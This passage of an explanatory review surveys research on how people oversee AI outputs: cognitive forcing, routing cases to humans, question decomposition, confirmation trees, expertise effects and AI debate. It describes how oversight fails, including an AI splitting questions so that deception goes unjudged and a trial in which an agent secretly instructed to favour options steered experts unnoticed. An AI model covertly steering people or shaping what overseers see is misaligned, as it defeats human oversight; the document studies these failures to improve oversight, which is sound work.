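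In the first study, people used the agent's ordinary log, which lists every action and includes screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common mistake, which the agent made six times, was to estimate the price for a child when it couldn't find it. Only three of the six people noticed the estimate.

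The second study tried three ways of summarising the log:

- a flowchart of the agent's steps;
- a short text with links to the relevant screenshots;
- a specification, which lists the requirements of the task, whether the agent met each one, and what the agent assumed along the way.

People caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why people did worst with the flowchart. The flowchart shows that the agent visited the right website, but the agent may still have misread a price there.

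The third study compared the original log with a full interface that the researchers built around the specification. Each person judged four results with each version, and half of the results were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the original log, a difference that could easily be chance. Judging by the reported averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each version, so the whole gain came from two right results that people had rejected when using the original log.

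People who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who missed an error were more confident that the result was right, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

The green ticks beside completed requirements could explain this. The researchers prepared the checklist from the agent's own log, so any requirement the log wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. The ticks therefore gave overseers a verdict that was wrong in the cases they most needed to catch. Jain and colleagues improved accuracy by removing verdicts and keeping the evidence, and the same change might be worth testing here.

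### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach keeps the display but changes when people see it. *Cognitive forcing* adds a step that makes people think about the case themselves instead of quickly accepting the AI's answer. In the usual version, they must commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as the clerk does.

The best-known test is Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to take one of three extra steps: answer first and then have the chance to revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

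The analysis included 199 people. These are the results for picking the right ingredient, averaged over the forcing steps:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Forcing reduced overreliance on those questions by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on them than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged, and the averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters, where the AI was right, fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing apparently led people to reject more good suggestions as well as more bad ones.

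Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If forcing had the same two effects with an AI that was right 95% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points. The effects might well change with a better AI, but a drop in overreliance alone doesn't show that a protocol helps.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing steps, so their experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than the other two, either. A 30-second delay may help as much as committing to an answer in writing. People also found the forcing versions more complex, and they tended to give lower trust and preference ratings to the designs under which they did better when the AI was wrong. In those cases, forcing raised accuracy on the ingredient by 21 points among people who enjoy effortful thinking and by 17 points among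 everyone else.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In the seven clinical studies discussed earlier, all the clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis first, and many then stuck with wrong ones. A 2026 heart-sound trial also tested cognitive forcing with physicians.

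When people must complete an extra step before reviewing an AI's work, what they think about during that step may matter more than the interruption. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people using AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and some had to do both. A control group went straight to the draft.

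Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't make the task feel more demanding. Adding the "what if" questions didn't reduce overreliance further and may have made it worse. In separate interviews, people who tried both kinds thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although they were less effective. Participants in the carbohydrate experiment also tended to prefer designs that protected them less from overreliance, so an organisation that chooses a protocol by asking overseers which they prefer could easily pick a bad one.

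### Sending only some cases to people

All the protocols so far put a person on every case, whereas routing sends people only some of them.

The routing rule in the fact-checking study accepts the model's verdict if its confidence is above 62% and otherwise takes a majority vote of human raters. This sent the 280 hard sentences to people and left 1,638 to the model. The human vote was right on 71.3% of the hard sentences, compared with the model's 60.5%, so accuracy over the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. By the r/s condition, the ratio people need in order to beat the model falls from 1.7 on all the sentences to about 0.6 on the hard ones, so they could overrule the model at every disagreement and still be more accurate than it.

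Showing the raters evidence as well brought the total to 91.3%. This is one of the clearer cases of synergy with an AI that is better than people overall. Both figures are probably slightly too high. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, although a range of other thresholds also beat the model. The raters who saw the evidence could also have taken part in earlier rounds. In the last round, practised raters with no evidence reached 90.3% under the same rule, so practice may account for part of the final two-point gain.

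In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found much less benefit from routing on a wider range of tasks. Their 1,886 questions came from nine datasets covering specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 lay people answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The researchers dropped a dataset on which the model was nearly perfect and set aside some questions to tune the rules, which left 952 for the test.

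The model alone got 68.9% of these questions right, and a majority vote of people got 49.9%. The best routing rule got 69.3%. Its gain of 0.4 points over the model alone is about four questions, and the study was far too small to rule out chance.

One reason is that the model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. But a perfect routing rule would have sent exactly those questions to people and reached 77.8% accuracy. The actual rule captured less than a twentieth of that possible gain, so the larger problem was identifying those questions. In the fact-checking study, the model's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. In this study, its confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, and on the deception tasks it distinguished them no better than chance.

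Xu and colleagues suggest using signals other than the model's confidence. On one of the deception datasets, people were good at spotting attempts to manipulate someone, while the model was good at spotting technical threats. A rule based on the type of case might exploit this difference, but nobody has tested one on these data.

The researchers also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. One method showed them the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, so people with its help were ahead by less than one question. Most of their improvement came from adopting the model's correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance. The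 researchers showed two answers so that people would compare them, but people tended to fix on the first, even when the second was correct.

### Splitting a question into parts

The other method that Xu and colleagues tried divides each question instead of dividing the pile of questions. It works like this:

1. The model breaks the question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and answers each with a confidence score.
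2. People answer the parts on which the model's confidence is below 80%, and may also correct the others.
3. The model combines all the answers into a final one.

Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that required web searches, 18 on a set of very hard academic questions and 25 on questions about long texts. It fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All four figures come from small numbers of questions. In the long-text tests, people received only 0.5% of the smaller questions, so nearly all of the gain must have come from the model's own work on those questions rather than from oversight.

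The method failed completely on the three deception datasets, where the task was to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving deceptively. Its reported result was 0%. If the conversation was about gardening, the model split it into questions about gardening. None of these questions covered whether the AI was being deceptive, so nobody judged that, even if they answered the questions they were given well.

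A better prompt might fix this particular mistake, and the researchers tested only one way of splitting the questions. The more general problem is that whoever splits a question decides what the overseer sees, and here the AI did the splitting. An overseer who sees only the parts can't easily tell that the important one is missing.

### Choosing a protocol from measured responses

Displays and routing rules can be combined in far too many ways to test them all. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes a shortcut for yes-or-no questions, which is to measure how accurate people are after seeing each possible probability from the AI, then work out the best protocol from those measurements alone.

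Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, its accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x. Let V(x) be the accuracy of people who have seen x. The best protocol gives people the cases where V(x) is higher than the AI's accuracy and leaves the rest to the AI.

To estimate the curve, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw probabilities from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024, and could search the web themselves. Here are four points on the curve:

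| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of people who see it | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | People |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | People |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

People should make the decision themselves when the probability is between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they don't just follow the AI, although they would do better if they did.

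The curve also shows whether hiding the AI's probability could help, for example by keeping people from getting lazy. Suppose the AI gives half the statements a 24% probability of being true and the other half 81%. People who see these figures average 76% accuracy, but they would get about 63% if they saw only the overall average of 52.5%. Hiding the separate figures can help only where people do better with the average, and Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of this. People did spend about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided, but the better information more than made up for the lost effort.

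The researchers then tested five protocols on another 2,000 people. The table includes the AI alone for comparison:

| Protocol | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
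| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

The curve's predictions were within 1.6 points of all these results. Routing changed people's effect on the AI's accuracy from negative to slightly positive. With routing in place, showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

This seems to conflict with the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which help on the routed cases did improve accuracy. The results probably differ because the studies gave different kinds of help. When the AI has low confidence, its probability is close to 50% and gives overseers almost no information, but quotations it found in a web search can still be informative.

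A more elaborate way of combining the answers wouldn't have gained much. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal formula for combining the AI's probabilities with people's own would be right 75.3% of the time. When people decided everything themselves, they fell short of this, mainly because they trusted their own research too much. Statements they declared definitely false were true 29% of the time. Correcting this overconfidence would have added an estimated 1.7 points, while getting them to give the AI its proper weight would have added only 0.1. Radiologists in earlier work also under-used AI, but they did so because they trusted it too little. Training that helps one group of overseers might therefore do nothing for another.

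Because the curve describes people and not the AI, the researchers could estimate the effect of a better model without running another experiment. In an August 2026 update, they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model at the time, and gave it web access. The AI alone would now be right 86.4% of the time. The share of cases that should go to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the accuracy they add would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4. Letting people decide every case would lower accuracy by more than 3 points.

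Even the 0.4 is doubtful, because when the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they found that 12 had wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key. The estimate also assumes that people respond to a given probability the same way whichever model it comes from, and that the cases that are hard for a better model are no harder for people than those that were hard for GPT-4o.

### Settling disagreements with a second person

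The *hybrid confirmation tree* needs neither a confidence score nor data about past responses. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, describe the steps:

1. A person and an AI answer the same yes-or-no question separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers, and that answer is final.

At least one person therefore approves every decision, which may matter where the law or the public expects human control. With h for the accuracy of each person and a for the AI's, and with independent errors, the accuracy of the tree is

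ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and both people are right. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the AI.

Suppose the people are 70% accurate and the AI is 80% accurate. The tree gets 82.6% right, which is better than the AI alone or a majority vote of three people (78.4%). It needs the second person in 38% of cases, so it averages 1.38 human answers per question, compared with 2.42 for a majority vote that stops once two people agree.

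In the r/s condition, the second person makes r equal to h and s equal to 1 − h. The tree then beats the AI alone only if

a/(1 − a) < [h/(1 − h)]²

With two people who are each 70% accurate, the tree can improve on an AI that is up to 84.5% accurate. If the people are each 90% accurate, the limit is 98.8%. The protocol is the same in both cases, so whether the tree is worth using with a strong AI depends on the people's skill.

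Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing datasets: two on skin cancer, two on world events, and one each on deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. It beat the three-person majority vote on all six, by 2.3 points on rearrest and by up to 10.4 points on one of the skin cancer sets, while using 28% to 44% fewer human answers. It also beat majority votes of 15 people. But it did worse than the AI alone on all six, including the rearrest data, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than people.

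The formula overestimates how well this works because people tend to make the same mistakes. In five of the six datasets, two people's answers were more closely related than a person's and the AI's. When the first person is wrong and the AI is right, the second person is therefore more likely than the formula predicts to repeat the first person's mistake and reject the AI's correct answer.

The tree can still be useful where one kind of error is much worse than the other. Most AI systems produce a probability, and the organisation decides how high it must be to count as a yes. Three people voting by simple majority have no such threshold to adjust. If the threshold is so low that the AI flags a drug combination as dangerous at the slightest suspicion, two people must separately judge the combination safe before the tree clears it. If the threshold is so high that the AI almost never raises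 a flag, two people must agree that a combination is dangerous before the tree reports it.

These results come from recombining answers that people had already given independently. In a working system, the second person would probably know that a case had reached them because of a disagreement. Knowing this might lead them to check more carefully or to guess which side the AI was on, and the reanalysis can't show which would happen.

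## How much does expertise add, with and without a good protocol?

Expertise adds a lot in the hybrid confirmation tree, because more accurate people can improve on a much stronger AI. But people in the tree answer without seeing the AI's answer, and experts rarely work that way. They usually talk to the AI throughout a job and form their opinions partly from what it tells them, so their expertise helps only if they apply it.

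### Experts following an agent

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial published that October. They recruited 50 analysts who practise causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effect of an intervention. Each analyst had to use data from a fictional farming cooperative to estimate how much an advisory programme had raised productivity, and then recommend expanding or ending it. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

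Four decisions stood between the data and the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs;
- compare farms' levels of productivity after adjusting for other differences, or compare how productivity changed over time;
- cover the whole membership, or only the enrolled farms;
- weight farms by how much they produce, or count them equally.

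A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. A coin flip set which option the agent would favour for every decision and for the recommendation itself. The agent had a hidden instruction to argue for that option honestly and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and none suspected, according to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

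Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. They were therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

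The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the earlier decisions had already determined much of the result. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's four analytical preferences alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86% figure.

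When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but their explanations rarely acknowledged where those decisions came from. An organisation that asks experts to justify their decisions as proof of independent thinking would have learned very little from these explanations.

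People also do this without AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the listed price influenced their judgments as strongly as the students'. The students admitted this influence, while most of the estate agents denied it.

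Both options were defensible, so the trial measured deference, not error, and can't supply values for r or s. Some of the deference may have been sensible, because the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject. Someone with no opinion on how to weight farms loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

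Working with the agent even looks like a good idea when judged by errors. According to a Chinese news report on the trial, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes without AI to 65 with it.

Experts who use the same AI agent risk ending up with one opinion. When nobody told the agent which side to take, it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If ten teams analyse a question with that agent and agree, their agreement may be little stronger evidence than a single judgment. An expert's check of an AI's work may likewise add little if the expert has already adopted the AI's assumptions, because the expert's errors will overlap with the AI's. Shared errors also raise the r/s ratio that an overseer needs.

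IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise and education didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence on the analysts. Expertise may still make a difference that the trial couldn't detect, since everyone in it was a practitioner and there were no novices to compare them with. Just under a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. The trial also used only one way of working, so it covers a single cell of the four-cell table, the expert working ad hoc. It suggests that the score in that cell may depend more on the agent's views than on the expert's.

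### A mistake that most experts missed

Ma and colleagues gave 20 professionals, including novices, a task that contained a real error to catch. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions pointed out that the dataset didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute from the other variables.

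On its own, the agent builds this substitute from the same variables it then uses to make predictions. The model appears to be at least 90% accurate, but it is only recovering a definition the agent made up. Data scientists call this *label leakage*. A notebook with leakage looks complete and runs without errors, so people can notice the problem only if they understand how the label was made or wonder why the accuracy is so high.

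Ma and colleagues split participants into 8 experts and 12 novices based on self-rated data-science expertise. On questions about what they had just built, the experts scored 51% and the novices 22%. The experts' notebooks also scored higher for validity, 59% against 50%, although the novices' notebooks scored about 15 points higher for completeness. In a study this small, a nine-point difference in validity could easily be due to chance.

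Fifteen people got as far as a working model. Four of the six experts among them (67%) and seven of the nine novices (78%) submitted a model with label leakage, and none of these 11 noticed. If one more expert had missed it, the experts' miss rate would have been higher than the novices'. The only two participants who showed that they had recognised or avoided the problem were professional data scientists.

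Expertise seems to have raised the best results without raising the worst. No novice scored above 60% for understanding, while one data scientist scored 100%. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them delegated the whole job to three subagents (agents that the main agent launches to do parts of the work), chose not to look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

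The study can't show whether the better experts did well because of their knowledge or their way of working. Four people reviewed the agent's work critically, and their notebooks averaged 62% for validity, compared with 52% among people who reviewed it superficially. All four were experts, so there were no novices who worked the same way to compare them with.

Some signs suggest that the method depends on expertise. One novice, a designer, spent the session asking the agent questions, built almost nothing, and couldn't recall the specifics afterwards. Another said while reading the agent's output, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". The second novice's notebook scored 38% for validity.

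Catching other mistakes seems to depend more on procedure than on knowledge. Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without any AI, and more than half caught most of the errors visible in the text. But nobody, expert or novice, caught a passage that reported correlations of about −0.005 and then explained what a negative correlation would mean. The data scientists all knew that −0.005 is practically zero, but they hadn't compared the explanation with the number. A protocol could require that comparison for every stated conclusion.

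Novices were also more likely than experts to overstate how closely they supervise. Before the session, participants rated their usual involvement on a five-point scale, and the researchers later rated how involved they had been during the session. Seven of the 12 novices had overstated their involvement and none had understated it. Of the eight experts, three had overstated it and five had understated it. The first rating was about ordinary work and the second about an unfamiliar task, which may explain part of the gap. Still, novices who decide for themselves how much to check will probably check less than they promise.

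### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

A much larger dataset shows a clearer benefit from expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read the transcripts and rated each person's expertise in the task at hand, rather than in programming generally, on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by telling the agent exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and spotting the case it gets wrong.

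The analysis compared sessions with the same type of work, subject, month and estimated value, and adjusted for whether the person worked in software:

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Verified success means the person achieved their goal and the transcript contains solid evidence of it, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

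Moving from novice to intermediate brought most of the benefit, and moving from intermediate to expert added much less. Tetlock's political forecasters showed a similar pattern. If this pattern holds for oversight, an organisation would gain more by teaching the clerk some pharmacology than by replacing a competent pharmacist with a pharmacology professor.

Programming experience mattered less than knowledge of the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

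These figures may partly reflect process skill, because the model judged expertise by how precisely people gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. Good checking habits would raise the rating of someone with average knowledge. How the session went could also affect the rating, since people whose work is going badly may sound like novices. The adjustments for task and occupation don't remove either problem.

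Success is also not the same as good oversight, because a user who overlooks an error and tells the agent that everything works adds to the evidence of success. If novices overlook more errors, the true gap between novices and experts is wider than it appears in the table. Experts also had more to check after each prompt. A typical expert prompt led to 12 agent actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice prompt.

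### Does experience protect people from wrong advice?

Medical researchers have measured this more directly, by showing the same cases to people with different amounts of experience. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment on *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. They asked 27 radiologists to put mammograms into standard categories of cancer risk. The radiologists saw suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that they categorised correctly:

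| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to get the answer right, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong.

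The overall value of this experience depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the percentages stayed the same, the very experienced group would lead the inexperienced group by 9.5 points with an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, but by only 3.8 points with one that is wrong 5% of the time. An average over all cases therefore makes experience look less useful as the AI improves, even though it still adds 26 points when the AI is wrong.

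Tschandl and colleagues (2020) tested several kinds of decision support with about 300 clinicians of varying experience. The clinicians diagnosed pictures of skin lesions, first alone and then with one kind of support. Seeing the AI's probability for each possible diagnosis raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing only the probability that the lesion was malignant, or a set of similar pictures with known diagnoses, didn't improve accuracy. The least experienced clinicians gained the most from good support, but faulty AI misled clinicians at every level, including experts.

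Later work found similar differences between levels of experience. Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024) pooled such studies in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*. With AI, clinicians caught 81.1% of skin cancers, up from 74.8% without it, and correctly cleared 86.1% of harmless lesions, up from 81.5%. Clinicians at all levels of experience improved, and non-dermatologists improved the most.

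These results match the pattern in the invented four-cell table, where expertise adds less once everyone has help. But they aren't quite evidence about protocols, because a novice who copies an accurate AI will perform more like an expert without getting better at oversight. When the AI is wrong, the novice will fall behind again, as the inexperienced radiologists did.

Assistance can also make the most skilled people perform worse. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers who interpreted cases with and without computer-aided detection, a tool that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers missed significantly more of the difficult cancers when they used it. Six readers are too few to be sure, but if the effect is real, a protocol that helps the average overseer might need an exception for the best ones.

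These studies are hard to compare partly because they define experience differently. Ma and colleagues relied mostly on self-reported skills. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* grouped 41 readers by their performance on introductory rounds of a diagnosis game. A test like this is probably a better guide to expertise than years in practice, because a doctor can keep making the same mistake for years if no one points it out.

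### Experts with a procedure

If experts often don't use what they know, a procedure that makes them use it could help them as much as it helps novices. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience followed such a procedure. They watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including factual accuracy and pacing. Then they saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. Their instructions included a warning that the AI could be wrong.

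The experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. Whether the AI needed their help is less clear, because it depends on the answer key. Against the main key, the AI's average error was 0.55, but the person who made that key had read the AI's comments, which favours the AI. Against a key made only from the experts' first ratings, the AI's error was 0.85 and the typical expert's was 0.87.

Dong and colleagues had also replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the originals. They analysed 26 of these, 17 too harsh and 9 too generous. The experts' agreement ratings separated the wrong scores from accurate ones with an AUC of 0.77. For a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one accurate score, there was a 77% chance that the experts agreed less with the wrong one, compared with 50% if they had been guessing.

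The experts could therefore tell fairly often that something was wrong, but that knowledge went unused because revising a score was optional. A rule that required sending every low-agreement score to a second expert would have used it.

The study provides little evidence about domain expertise, however. The researchers left out planted errors that people could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. This made the answer key more reliable, but it removed the errors on which specialists should have had the greatest advantage. The study also included no novices. Everyone followed the same steps, so some of the improvement may have come just from scoring the videos a second time.

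A trial published in November 2026 did randomly assign experts to different procedures. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They describe all 48 as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Half the participants saw the AI's classification before they listened. The other half answered first, as in the cognitive forcing experiments, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's.

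Everyone was told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had failed.

In the first block, participants got 81% right, which was worse than the AI alone. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than people who listened without it, and their accuracy fell to 58% by the last block. Answering before seeing the AI's answer didn't help overall. In the last block, people who answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

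That result is odd, because people who answer first already have an independent opinion. The accuracy of their first answers didn't fall over the four blocks, so they must have given up correct answers in favour of an AI that, by the end, was never right. Their confidence in their first answers fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

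In the seven clinical studies discussed earlier, clinicians also answered first, and many then kept wrong answers when the AI was right, whereas participants in this trial gave up right answers when the AI was wrong. Answering first evidently doesn't determine how people respond when the AI disagrees with them. The clerk's protocol requires holding the case when there is a disagreement, but neither group in this trial had a rule for disagreements. In the last block, holding every disagreement would have stopped the AI's error whenever the participant's first answer was right.

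Experience didn't affect the results either. Only 11 of the 48 doctors were past their residency, though, and about one in nine of the participants worked in cardiology, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Hardly anyone realised that the AI was failing. Six people mentioned its declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did when asked directly. The decline was hard to notice because each person saw too few cases. A doctor who is 75% accurate alone and makes errors independently of the AI would disagree with it on about 3 of the first ten recordings and 4 or 5 of the next ten, a difference that could be chance. Across 24 doctors, disagreements would rise from about 72 to 108 out of 240, which would be hard to miss.

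So hospitals may do better to look for AI malfunctions themselves than to expect each doctor to notice them. Schlicker and colleagues recommend sharing responsibility in this way. Having doctors give their answers before seeing the AI's would then be useful even if it doesn't improve their decisions, because the hospital can only count genuine disagreements if it has answers that the AI didn't influence.

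### Comparing the two effects

The studies that allow a comparison of protocol and expertise within the same experiment don't consistently favor either. In the tutoring study by Chen and colleagues, AI help added more than being a tutor did. In the skin lesion study, the display format determined whether people improved at all, and experience affected how much they improved. In the heart-sound trial, neither experience nor answering first helped.

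Each of these comparisons is slightly unfair to either expertise or protocol. Chen and colleagues' tutors had no real advantage in expertise. The heart-sound trial tested a weak protocol, with no rule for settling disagreements, on a group with few senior doctors. Experience helped more in Anthropic's coding data and the mammography experiment, but neither included a better procedure. A convincing comparison would need people who clearly differ in skill and a protocol that specifies what to do when they disagree with the AI.

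The evidence indicates that experts working without a protocol often perform much worse than their knowledge would allow. They accept an agent's assumptions, skip comparisons they could easily make, and change right answers to wrong ones. Protocols could therefore help experts more than their qualifications would suggest.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires both good design and competent overseers. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

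The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date these duties would start for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and education, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Only one rule in the two articles specifies how overseers should reach a decision. Article 14 forbids organisations to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. This rule is a protocol in the strict sense, and it also requires competence.

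An invented example shows how the two requirements work together. Suppose a novice wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and an expert wrongly confirms 10%. If their errors are independent, two novices would both confirm 9% of false matches, slightly fewer than one expert, and two experts would both confirm 1%. But if both novices are fooled by the same faces, as people often are, they could both confirm up to 30%, and the single expert would be the better safeguard whenever that figure exceeded 10%.

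## Can debate and AI critiques let non-experts judge stronger models?

A second person checking the same case adds little safety if the same mistakes fool both people. In *debate*, the second check comes from another AI. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know much less than either model picks one of the answers.

Suppose an AI tells the clerk that two medicines are safe together because neither affects the heart. The clerk sees nothing wrong with that. A second model, arguing that the combination is dangerous, replies that the first medicine slows the breakdown of the second, which then builds up in the blood. It quotes the warning from the leaflet, which the clerk would never have thought to look for but can easily read.

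In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to oversee AI. Their argument assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater who makes a false claim gives the opponent something to attack. If the debater defends it with another false claim, the opponent can attack that one too, and the dispute narrows until it reaches a point the judge can check. The judge needs only enough knowledge to settle that point. If lies are as easy to defend as truths, or too tangled for the opponent to expose, the judge will side with whoever argues better.

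Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used a typical set of rules:

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers and estimates how likely each is to be right.
2. Each debater gets one of the answers at random, and both write an opening statement without seeing the other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions and gives a new estimate, and the debaters reply.
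4. Step 3 repeats until the judge ends the debate. The judge's last estimate is the decision.

Judges earned more points for assigning a higher probability to the right answer and lost a few for each extra round, so they had a reason to stop once they no longer expected to learn much. They saw the debaters' replies only after both had arrived, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed which one was lying.

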